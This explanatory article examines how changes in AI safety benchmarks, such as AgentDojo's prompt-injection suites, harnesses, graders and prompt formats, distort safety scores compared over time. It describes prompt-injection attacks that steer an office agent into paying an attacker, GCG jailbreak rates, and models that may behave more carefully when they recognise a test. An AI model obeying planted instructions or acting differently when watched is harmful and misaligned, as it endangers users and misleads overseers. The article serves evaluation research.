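# Changes in AI safety benchmarks and the comparison of results over time

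## What a safety score is made of and what can change in it

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to estimate how readily an AI system causes harm or lets someone use it to cause harm. Developers and outside testers run these benchmarks on new models, often as part of an evaluation suite, a collection of benchmarks that one group maintains and runs together. The result is usually a percentage. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures.

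A longitudinal claim is a claim that some property of AI systems has risen or fallen over time, for instance that AI agents (models that act through software tools such as a mail program) obey fewer malicious instructions than they did last year. Developers use such claims to decide whether to release a model, since the obvious comparison is with the model it replaces. Outside evaluators use them to advise clients and governments. Regulators need them too, and some have begun to set conditions for the evidence. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute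 NIST, lists business managers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Most of the public hears only the headline claim that the new model is safer than the old one.

That conclusion requires two scores from the same measurement, but the measurement has often changed between them. Versioning drift is a change in a benchmark, the software that runs it, the scoring or the resource limits while the results keep the same name. If the change is so large that old and new scores can no longer be compared directly, it is called a comparability break.

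### One test from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an office assistant that runs on a language model to go through the morning's email and pay any bill that is due. One message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to send money to the attacker's account. When the assistant has finished, a program checks the bank records to see whether the money went to that account.

Security researchers call this attack a prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of the inbox as text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely available benchmark built around such attacks. The example follows its design, except that AgentDojo keeps email and banking in separate suites. Its main safety figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which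 an attacker gets the agent to do what the attacker wants, so a lower rate is safer. An agent that did nothing would score zero, so AgentDojo also reports how many of the users' tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack.

A safety score is calculated from results on a set of task items, so changing the set can change the score. In AgentDojo, each item pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The original version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking), and pairing them within each setting gave 629 cases. The office setting began with six attacker goals. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, part of a collection of ready-to-run tests from the UK AI Security Institute, lists 14. If the added goals take more steps to carry out than the original ones, an agent may fail at more of them, which would lower the attack success rate.

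The items run in an environment made up of the mock inbox, calendar and bank account, and the tools the agent uses to read and change them. Like any software, these have bugs. AgentDojo's tool for moving a calendar appointment used to compute the wrong end time when the agent had not specified one, and the maintainers fixed it in version 0.1.25, according to the release log in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*. After that fix, any case that depends on a rescheduled meeting could have a different result, even if the same model made the same calls.

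The next component is the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts. AgentDojo's default prompt states that the model works for Emma Johnson, an employee of the company Blue Sparrow Tech, and gives a few rules about using tools. It contains no warning about instructions inside emails, and a tester who adds a one-sentence warning may get a lower attack success rate from the same model. The wording of the attack also affects the score. AgentDojo's standard attack is written as an important message from the user that addresses the model by name and asks it to do the attacker's task first. If the template still uses the name of last year's model, the new model is tested on a slightly different attack.

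The harness, which some writers call the "scaffold", is the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and collects what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives separate names to the part that runs and records the test and the part that lets the model act. Errors at the boundary between the two can be hard to notice. Liu (2026) explains in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that in many interactive tests the scoring program runs only if the conversation ends in a particular way. The software usually records a missing grade as a failure, so a new harness that ends conversations differently can lower a capability score even if the model hasn't changed. In an attack test, the same error would make the agent look safer, because an ungraded attack would be recorded as a failed one.

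*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that agent scores are properties of the model and harness together, though people tend to present them as properties of the model. The argument extends to safety outcomes.

The resource budget is the time, memory, computing power and output length allowed for a task. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, also counts retries and the number of model calls among the limits on how far an agent can search. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming work on business software, raised its time limit per attempt from 30 to 60 minutes with version 0.4. More time could well worsen the office assistant's safety score, because an agent that runs out of time before it reaches the planted email cannot obey it. With another half hour, the agent may pay the bills but also follow the email and send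 money to the attacker.

A grader then turns the agent's conduct into a number. The grader can be code, a person or a model, and a grader that is a language model is called a judge. AgentDojo uses code, which inspects the agent's answer and compares the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a judge because a planted message good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. Checking the state of the bank account as well as the agent's answer also guards against an agent that reports something it did not do.

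Scoring code can still be wrong. In version 0.1.15, the AgentDojo maintainers repaired the checks for two attacker goals in the office setting because, in some edge cases, the old code had marked an attack as failed when the model had carried it out. On those cases, the repair can only have made agents look less safe. It was plainly the right change, but as with a good deal of versioning drift, the later score is more accurate and still not directly comparable with the earlier one.

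After grading, an averaging rule turns hundreds of single results into one percentage. AgentDojo normally reports the share of all cases in which the attacker succeeds. It can also try several attack wordings on each case and count the attack as successful if any of them works, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. The two rules can give the same agent very different scores, both of them accurate. If an attack has a 10% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

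A score can also change in a subtler way, because every case counts equally and a setting with more cases therefore has more weight in the average. With six attacker goals and 40 user tasks, office work supplied 240 of the 629 original cases, or 38%. With 14 goals, and the other settings roughly unchanged, it supplies about 59%. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers succeed in 10% of office cases and 50% of all others, and that the added goals are no harder than the old ones. The overall attack success rate then drops from about 35% to about 26%, although no kind of attack has become less effective.

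The last thing that can change is the model behind its service address. Testers rarely have the model itself, so they send requests to a provider under the model's name. The provider may run the same model in a compressed form that stores its numbers less precisely, cut the length of text it accepts, or introduce a mistake in how it formats messages. NAAIMES warns that such changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. Whether they count as changes in the model depends on the claim being made. They matter to someone buying the service, who gets the degraded version, but results from that version should be kept out of the data when the question is whether a training method made the model safer.

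### What versioning drift gets confused with

Longitudinal comparisons are meant to detect real changes in the model, which can happen while its name stays the same. *Version Drift*, from the newsletter tairc, describes how Google moves its "latest" labels to each new release, while OpenAI offers dated snapshots that customers can keep using. A tester who used a "latest" label in March and again in September may have tested two models. The newsletter's term "version drift" covers this case and several others, but versioning drift in the narrower sense covers only changes in the measurement. A difference between two scores can reflect changes in both the model and the measurement.

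A score can also change because test items have leaked, meaning that the test stays the same but a developer has trained a newer model on data that contains its text. AgentDojo's tasks, attack wordings and recorded conversations are all public. A model could learn from them to ignore that particular "important message" but still obey the same request in other words. Its attack success rate would fall, but it would be no safer against an attacker who reworded the request. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason. The other common remedy is to write new items, which protects against leaks but introduces versioning drift.

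A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. An inbox full of invented colleagues at Blue Sparrow Tech does not look much like a real one, and a model that notices this may be more careful than it would be at work. This can happen even if the test has not leaked or changed. If newer models recognise tests more often than older ones did, scores can improve year after year with no matching improvement in use. NAAIMES notes that a model may have recognised a test even if its written reasoning contains no remarks like "this seems to be a test".

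In principle, rerunning the old model, with its weights (the numbers that training produced) unchanged, on the current version of the test separates these cases fairly well. If the result differs from the original by more than chance, the test or the way the provider serves the model has changed. Leaks into a newer model's training data cannot cause that difference, and neither can a newer model's ability to recognise tests. The check is less clear when testers rewrite the inbox to make it more realistic, because the old model may then recognise the test less often too. In that case, versioning drift acts partly through recognition, and a rerun cannot show how much of the difference arose that way.

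### Announced, logged and accidental changes

Some changes to a benchmark are clearly labeled. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave its modified copy of AgentDojo a separate name, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and states in the description that it fixed some bugs in the original task suites. When the original maintainers repaired AgentDojo's travel setting, they gave the benchmark a new version number. A careful reader who sees different names or version numbers will know to ask what changed.

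The version numbers that NAAIMES recommends reflect the kind of edit made to a benchmark, not how much the edit changes scores. The first number goes up for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. A one-line correction to a grader counts as a bug fix, but it may change a safety score more than a redesign does.

Other changes are recorded only in a software log. The AgentDojo entry for version 0.1.16 includes the line "Updated some checks in the banking suite", but doesn't specify which checks changed or whether scores might rise or fall. Someone comparing attack success rates from two papers probably won't read the log, and the papers may not give the version. This is a silent change, meaning one that readers can't tell from the published score, even if a software log records it.

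Some changes are unintentional. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task drift" for tasks that change after release because they depend on something outside the benchmark, such as a software package, a public web service or the content of a web page. AgentDojo has had a similar problem, when model providers updated their interfaces and broke the code that called them. A crash is better than a silent change, because someone has to fix it. Liu also sorts grader changes by how visible they were, into those that maintainers announced, those that they listed without a warning about comparability, and those that raised no error. The last group included a command for re-scoring old runs that misidentified the type of run, rebuilt the wrong environment and still printed a score.

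The same could happen with the office assistant. If the attacker's text were on a live web page linked from one of the emails, and that page went offline, the assistant would follow the link, find nothing and pay the genuine bills. The program would check the attacker's account, find no transfer and record another failed attack.

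## When a difference between two scores shows a change in the model

Suppose a developer reports that attackers succeeded against last year's agent in 40% of attempts and against this year's in 25%. If the benchmark changed in between, the 15-point fall mixes two effects, and a little notation separates them. Write S(M, V) for the score of model M on version V of the test, where "version" covers everything except the model: the tasks, prompts, harness, grader and resource budget. Call the old model M1 and the new one M2. Then

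S(M2, V2) − S(M1, V1) = [S(M2, V2) − S(M1, V2)] + [S(M1, V2) − S(M1, V1)].

The first bracket compares the two models on the new version, which gives the part of the difference due to the model, and the second compares the old model on both versions, which gives the part due to the test. The equation always holds because the extra term, S(M1, V2), cancels. Developers often leave out this term, which is the old model's score on the new version. Without it, readers can't tell from a 15-point fall which model is safer. If the old model would have scored 20% on the new version, the new model is five points worse.

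### An invented example with all four scores

The attack success rates below are invented. They add the two scores that the developer in the example left out.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 28% |
| New model | 30% | 25% |

By the equation above, the change in the model accounts for 3 points of the fall (28 to 25) and the change in the test for 12 (40 to 28). An equally valid calculation uses the table's score for the new model on the old version. The change in the model then accounts for 10 points (40 to 30) and the change in the test for 5 (30 to 25). Both calculations give a total fall of 15 points.

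The answers differ because switching to version 2 lowered the old model's rate by 12 points and the new model's by only 5. Perhaps version 1 included a batch of crude attacks that the old model often obeyed and the new model mostly ignored, and version 2 dropped them. Dropping them would have removed part of the new model's advantage. The new model improved by 10 points on the old mix of attacks and by 3 on the new mix.

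Statisticians call the seven-point gap between those answers an interaction. It can arise even when a change to the benchmark alters every model's rate by the same proportion. If version 2 had cut every rate by three tenths, the old model would have gone from 40% to 28% and the new one from 30% to 21%, and the difference due to the model would still have shrunk from 10 points to 7.

In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) filled in all four cells with real data. They studied fact-checking systems that earn credit for a claim only if the answer is right and the supporting evidence is complete, so their two components are answers and evidence, but the algebra is the same. A better source of evidence raised the score by 9.61 points. The evidence accounts for 7.92 of those points if it changes first and 9.08 if the answers change first. The interaction is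 1.15 points, and the evidence accounts for most of the gain in either order. In the invented example, by contrast, the new model looks much safer in one order and hardly safer in the other.

Chen and Li also average the results from the two orders, an established method equivalent to the Shapley value in game theory. In the invented example, this would give an improvement of 6.5 points, which the new model shows on neither version. Reporting the separate improvements of 10 and 3 points is more informative.

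### What the margin of error leaves out

If each published score rests on 500 trials, the standard errors are about 2.2 and 1.9 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the usual rule for the standard error of a difference between two models, which is to square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. The result here is 2.9 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 6 points. The fall would therefore be between roughly 9 and 21 points, so sampling error alone would be unlikely to explain it.

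But that interval covers only sampling error, which comes from chance in the draw of cases and responses. Attributing the whole fall to the model includes the part caused by the test. This is an instrument error, and more trials don't average it out. With 50,000 trials for each score, the interval would shrink to about 0.6 points either way but still be centred on 15. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its intervals reflect the choice of tasks under a fixed setup and leave out systematic grading errors.

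The same calculation is more useful within one version. On version 1 the improvement is 10 points, give or take 6, so it is probably real. On version 2 it is 3 points, give or take 5.5, which is compatible with no improvement. A tester could usually narrow these intervals by comparing the models case by case, since both were tested on the same cases. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) recommends this because it removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. Across versions, case-by-case comparison works only for cases that stayed the same.

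Five hundred trials may also amount to fewer than 500 independent ones. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) points out that when a model's output is deterministic, repeating a request produces the same output and adds no new evidence. If the 500 trials were 50 cases run ten times each with identical results, the margin on the published fall would be about 18 points, and even the 15-point difference could be due to chance.

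A rerun can also mislead when the old model's average barely moves, because its scores on individual items may still have changed. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examined data from a study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median net change was 0.7 percentage points, but the median of the average absolute change per item was 6.8. Gains on some items had cancelled losses on others, which might not happen with the next model.

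### Rankings and thresholds

People often defend an altered benchmark on the grounds that it still ranks the models in the same order. That order matters for a leaderboard. Buchanan and colleagues found 28 tasks in need of repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, and called an audit of that size dangerous because a reordered leaderboard could undermine earlier claims about which agent was better.

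A stable order does much less for a claim about progress. Suppose version 2 lowers every model's attack success rate by exactly 12 points. The ranking is untouched, yet a developer who released last year's model under a new name could report a 12-point improvement. (Replacing a judge can cause just such a uniform shift, though it can also change the order of scores or flatten the differences between them, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) sets out.)

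Release decisions often require an absolute number. Yu and colleagues note that safety engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure, and no ranking can show whether a system meets such a target. Suppose a company releases only agents with an attack success rate below 35%. In the invented example, the old model would fail on version 1 and pass on version 2, although the model itself has not changed.

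This can happen with real scores. On the AgentDojo leaderboard of Debenedetti and colleagues, attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 7.3% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the adapted copy in the UK institute's Inspect Evals collection, the rates were 31.4% and 8.5%. Claude had the lower rate both times, but the gap was 40 points on the leaderboard and 23 in the copy, and GPT-4o was above the 35% line on the leaderboard and below it in the copy.

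### Why broken tasks can look like safety

When a tool crashes or a grade is missing, the case counts as a failure on a capability test and as safe behaviour on an attack test. On both tests, the measured success rate is (1 − b) × r, where b is the share of cases in which success is impossible and r is the success rate on the rest. If b is 20% and r is 50%, the measured rate is 40%. Repairing the broken cases raises it to about 50% if they are no harder than the others, which makes the same model look better on a capability test and ten points less safe on an attack test.

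Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt injection benchmark with a severe defect of this kind. Its harness planted the attacker's text only if a description field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise, it ran the case without the attack and gave no warning. Of 43 attacks, 39 never reached the test environment but still counted as attack trials.

An agent's own lack of skill has the same effect. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) studied attacks on web agents, and one agent, Agent-E, withstood 149 of them. It refused in 111 cases, and in the other 38 it ran out of time, got stuck on the page or took an invalid action. A more competent successor might well carry out some of those 38. The amount of reasoning effort can also change a safety score. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that could act in the physical world, and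 found that attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72% of the time at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. The model refused nothing at either setting. The extra effort, which would normally help on a capability test, made the model look much less safe.

Testers have tried several ways around this problem. Shaw describes a model that failed all ten trivial tool-use tasks as unmeasurable rather than secure. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the planted text. This is reasonable for testing one model, but it makes models harder to compare, because a better agent reaches more of the attacks and so its score is based on a different set of runs. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) counts invalid outputs first as safe and then as successful attacks, to see how much they could change the score. The share of valid outputs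 in that audit fell as low as 38.7%, and on an attack test with that share, the two scores would differ by 61 points.

Defects seem to be especially common in safety tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, compared with 25.7% overall. These defects do not all err in the same direction. Only six of the twelve that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* inflated safety, although they call this the default direction for a broken safety evaluation.

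Shaw also found a large error in the opposite direction, so researchers can't correct an old score by assuming that it overstated the model's safety. The audited scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted it to use, even if the agent used it for the user's own task. On the same recorded runs, that rule gave an attack success rate of 21.7%, while checking what the agent had done with the tool gave 1.2%.

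### Conditions for a valid comparison

A difference between two scores shows a change in the model only if both models ran on the same version of the benchmark. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes two ways to do this. One is backfill, which is rerunning the older model on the current version, and the other is freeze, which is running the new model on the old version. In its example, GPT-4o took one version of a machine-learning test and GPT-5 took a later one with a longer time limit, so the longer limit could explain some or all of GPT-5's higher score.

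Both methods give a fair comparison, but they measure different things. In the invented example, backfill gives the 3-point difference and freeze gives the 10-point difference, so a claim based on only one of them should name the benchmark version. Using both takes more testing but gives a more reliable result, because if the score falls on both versions, the direction of the change is at least clear for those two mixes of attacks. If the old model is no longer available, backfill is impossible, and comparing its score with one from a new version requires linking, a statistical method for placing the two scores on one scale.

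Each test case must also be one that the model could either pass or fail. Shaw's replacement harness won't start if the place for the attacker's text doesn't exist, if the user's task would never lead the agent to read it, or if a tool named in the attacker's goal is missing. These checks take little effort, and the first would have caught the 39 missing attacks.

Comparing two models on the same version of a test can still be unfair if someone built that version around one of them. NIST reports that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust than its predecessor against attacks that testers had used before. When red teamers wrote new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the measured attack success rate rose dramatically. The model was the same, so the rise came from the change in attacks. But running the new attacks on the predecessor would probably make it look more robust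 than it is, because the red teamers hadn't searched for its weaknesses when writing them. For tests of this kind, it makes more sense to have the same red team spend the same effort on each model than to reuse the same attacks.

### Whether large trends swamp the errors

AI systems can change so much between two tests that a few points of drift in the benchmark hardly matter. Results on WorkBench, a set of 690 office tasks, support this. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that the best agent of early 2024, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks, and that Claude Fable 5 completed 98% in June 2026. The benchmark had changed in the meantime, so Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 again. It scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. If we measure from 57%, the gain is about 41 points instead of 55. Corrections to the benchmark can't explain those 41 points,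 though some may come from leaked tasks, since the tasks have been public since 2024. Styles and Miller treat the trend as an upper bound on real progress.

Their safety result needs more care. GPT-4 caused harmful side effects, such as misaddressed emails, in 26% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5 did so in only 1.9%. But the 26% comes from the original benchmark and harness, and Styles and Miller give no such figure for GPT-4 on the corrected version. The closest substitute is GPT-4-turbo, a later model in the same family, which caused side effects in 22.3% of tasks on the corrected version. Claude Fable 5's rate is still about 20 points lower, so the reply probably holds here too.

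On some attack tests, repairing the benchmark can change the score greatly even when the model stays the same. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, repaired Agent Security Bench, which had given the agent attackers' tools even when the agent had not selected them. With GPT-4o as the model throughout, the attack success rate dropped from 74% to 9%, a larger change than the two-year gain on WorkBench. When they repaired AgentDojo, the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%, but the attack success rate stayed at 34%.

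The reply also gets weaker as agents get safer. Shaw's corrected test recorded one successful attack in 43 against a recent OpenAI model, a rate of 2.3% (95% interval 0.4% to 12.1%). With only one success, a single scoring mistake could double the rate or reduce it to zero.

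## The same model tested under different harnesses and formats

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 40 points apart on the AgentDojo leaderboard of Debenedetti and colleagues, but only 23 points apart in the UK institute's Inspect copy. Both groups tested the same dated releases, so a change in the models probably doesn't explain the difference. Both groups also report how much of the users' work the agents completed, which helps in looking for the cause.

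| | Leaderboard | Inspect copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | 47.69% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o: user tasks completed without attacks | 69.07% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o: user tasks completed under attack | 50.08% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: attacks that succeeded | 7.31% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: user tasks completed without attacks | 88.66% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: user tasks completed under attack | 77.27% | 71.9% |

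GPT-4o completed its users' tasks about equally well under both harnesses, so the Inspect harness can't simply have made it less capable. But under Inspect it followed planted instructions a third less often, a drop of 16 points that is more than six times its standard error. Claude's rise of about one point could easily be chance.

The two columns differ in task version, task set and harness. The Inspect copy fixes every task at version 1.2.1 and runs the agent and its tools with its own code. The leaderboard's 47.69% and 7.31% are 300 and 46 successes out of the original 629 cases. The Inspect copy's 68.8% and 83.3% fit 66 and 80 completed tasks out of 96, the number of user tasks it lists excluding two that need a computer terminal. With the copy's 14 attacker goals for office work, those 96 tasks make 944 attack cases.

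The added cases alone could almost explain GPT-4o's lower rate. If the same 300 attacks had succeeded again and every added one had failed, the rate would have been about 32%. But the same assumption would have lowered Claude's rate to about 5%, and it rose instead. Perhaps the added goals take more steps, and Claude could complete some that GPT-4o could not. Or perhaps the new harness made GPT-4o less likely to comply with the attacks. Running the original 629 cases in the Inspect harness would help separate these explanations, but neither group reports having done so.

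The 23-point gap is the better estimate of the difference between the two models, because the Inspect team ran both on the same day with the same code. The leaderboard runs were more than eight months apart, in June 2024 and February 2025. Running the Inspect copy today with its default settings gives a third set of cases, because the default includes the terminal tasks. By my count of the listed pairings, that set has 1,014 cases.

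### What the release log counts as a breaking change

AgentDojo versions 0.1.15, 0.1.16, 0.1.21 and 1.1.23 all repaired tasks or the checks that score them, but Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release log has "None" under "Breaking Changes" for each. A tester who looks only under that heading to see whether the benchmark changed between two runs could miss these repairs. Version 0.1.21 fixed "several bugs in tasks verifications", with links to seven reports. The entry for version 1.1.23 lists only "Fix various tasks" and four links.

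The maintainers used "breaking change" in the usual programming sense, meaning a change that may stop other people's code from working. The log lists several, such as a new data type for tool calls in version 0.1.12 and a new format for chat messages in version 0.1.30. A corrected security check can change the scores that code produces without stopping the code from working.

When the maintainers repaired the travel setting earlier, they gave the benchmark a new version number and, in the next release, reran the travel tasks on Google's Gemini models after fixing a problem with those models. The log entries for the later repairs mention no reruns. Judging by the models added in each release, the repairs in 0.1.15, 0.1.16 and 0.1.21 fell between the two leaderboard runs. Changes between benchmark versions may therefore also account for some of the leaderboard gap, but the log doesn't show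 how much.

### Three institutes and one maths test

Government testers have had similar trouble with a much simpler benchmark. In late 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre each ran GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, on the same model. All three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Their results differed, and after debugging together they traced the discrepancy to output parsing and token limits. David Gringras, a medical doctor, describes the exercise in his 2026 post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

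Output parsing is how the software finds the final answer in the model's text. If it looks for a number after a set phrase and the model words its conclusion differently, a correct solution counts as wrong. A token limit caps the length of the response, so a low limit can cut the model off before it reaches the answer. The post does not give the three scores, so it identifies two causes but not the size of their effects. The testers had to cooperate to find these causes, and someone comparing two published scores from different years usually has no such help.

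### Six models in four configurations

The exercise led Gringras to run one of the largest controlled experiments on this problem. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put 2,617 questions to six models in four configurations, which produced 62,808 responses. Gringras pre-registered the study, publicly recording the hypotheses and main analysis plan before collecting data.

The questions came from four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, often with passages that don't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with an opinion the user has expressed.

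In the direct configuration, the model just received the question. The other three configurations put a harness around it:

- ReAct let the model work in steps, with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- The critic harness had a second copy of the model review the answer, after which the first could revise it.
- Map-reduce had the model split the question into smaller ones, answered those in separate calls, and combined the results.

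Gringras analysed 60,112 of the responses. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro that had been mislabelled as Gemini 3 Pro.

Across the four benchmarks, the share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance that a change of up to 2 points in either direction would be too small to matter. The effects of ReAct and the critic met that standard, and the effect of map-reduce clearly did not.

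Even the two small averages need some care, because opposite effects on different benchmarks partly cancelled. The critic lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 points and raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1. A developer that added a critic to its harness between two reports could announce progress on truthfulness or a setback on bias, depending on which benchmark it ran.

The effects of map-reduce also depended on the model. Averaged over the benchmarks, it lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 by about 15 points each and hardly changed those of Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the sycophancy questions, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Map-reduce therefore narrowed the gap between the two models from 38 points to 2. This is a real instance of the interaction in the invented example above, and it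 makes it hard to correct old scores with a single conversion factor, because a factor estimated on Opus would move Llama 4's score in the wrong direction.

### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Gringras recorded the harness's internal calls and found that the answer options were getting lost. About half of the recorded questions had options when they entered map-reduce, but option markers appeared in only 8 of the 423 prompts for the smaller questions. The final call still included the whole question, but by then the model had already worked out partial answers without knowing the choices.

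To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to all of these prompts and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. Opus had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompts also told the model to take the options into account, so the experiment can't separate the effect of restoring the options from that of the added instruction.

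Much of the apparent loss of safety thus probably came from a fault in how the harness passed the test to the model. The drop still matters for judging a product, because anyone who deployed this harness would get the worse answers, but it is much weaker evidence that the underlying model is less safe.

Another map-reduce harness, built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, passed the original question to every worker. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek V3.2, it lowered accuracy by 4 points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28 points on the same questions. A report that mentions only map-reduce would omit the detail that mattered most, which is whether every worker received the original question.

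The wording of a harness's prompts can affect scores as much as the harness's structure. In a follow-up on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how forcefully the prompts told the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful version lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models had become too reluctant to answer, and the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6% on questions where the passage contained the answer.

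Several of the study's predictions failed. Gringras expected the harness not to affect TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them by 19 points. He also predicted that the critic would increase refusals of harmless requests, but it did not do so significantly, and only one of the harnesses produced the predicted rise in "unknown" answers on BBQ. Safety was expected to decline steadily as harnesses became more complex, but it stayed level until map-reduce and then dropped. The critic did reduce sycophancy as predicted, by about 2 points. An expert who had thought hard about these harnesses mostly could not predict which way a score would move, so a developer's assurance that a harness change "shouldn't matter" is weak evidence.

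### Multiple choice and open answers

The missing options raised the question of how much the scores depend on having options at all. Gringras tested this in a separate, exploratory experiment with 220 questions and five of the models. Each question appeared once as multiple choice and once as an open question. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers, with changes calculated before rounding.

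| | Questions | Multiple choice | Open answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

All three safety scores rose by roughly 5 to 20 points when the format changed from multiple choice to open answers. On sycophancy, the change also reversed the order of the leading models. GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice but trailed it 60.0% to 75.0% in open answers. On BBQ, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five models shrank from 6.7 points in multiple choice to 2.5 points in open answers, where two models scored 100%.

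The grader changed along with the format in these figures, because code scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge scored the open ones, and the judge may have been more generous. The controls were meant to test for this. A judge that was generous about everything should have raised the control scores too, but MMLU scores fell for every model, which is decent evidence against general leniency. The judge could still have been lenient on the safety questions, because it had different instructions for each benchmark. The other control adds little, since it has only ten questions and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points. Gringras names a stronger check, which is to rescore the open answers by hand without knowing where they came from, but nobody has done this.

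The figures have also changed since Gringras first published them. The early post gives BBQ's multiple-choice score as 83.0% and the gap as 16.2 points, while the revised paper gives 94.3% and 4.8 points. The open-answer score is the same in both. Citing the post would therefore overstate the effect on BBQ more than threefold. The sycophancy result, which is the largest, has not changed.

Gringras is unusually open about such problems. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring code searched the responses for a single capital letter and read the pronoun "I" as the model's answer. Fixing the code reduced the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15. In the main study, Llama 4 often discussed several options before choosing one. Scoring its last stated answer instead of its first raised its BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%. This 16.3-point increase is about as large as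 the difference in GPT-4o's attack rate between the two versions of AgentDojo.

The study has other limits. Gringras built the software mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test. Excluding Opus reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. A configuration error limited the harnesses to half the output length specified in the registered plan. The harnesses were also simpler than most commercial ones. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, but not prompt injection, deception or help with weapons, so the 5-to-20-point range can't be assumed to apply to tests of those three.

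### Small choices in attack tests and question wording

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment on attacks. It used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that will get a model to comply with a harmful request. The experiment kept the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and varied details that a paper might well omit: the template that marks where the user's message begins and ends, the rule for which characters the attack may use, and the precision with which the computer stores the model.

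The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across setups that a careful researcher might choose. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's text, lowered it to 47%. In a separate test on an older Llama model, an error in handling spaces reduced the rate by 28%. A different template and a compressed model could therefore account for all of a defence's apparent 14-point reduction in attack success.

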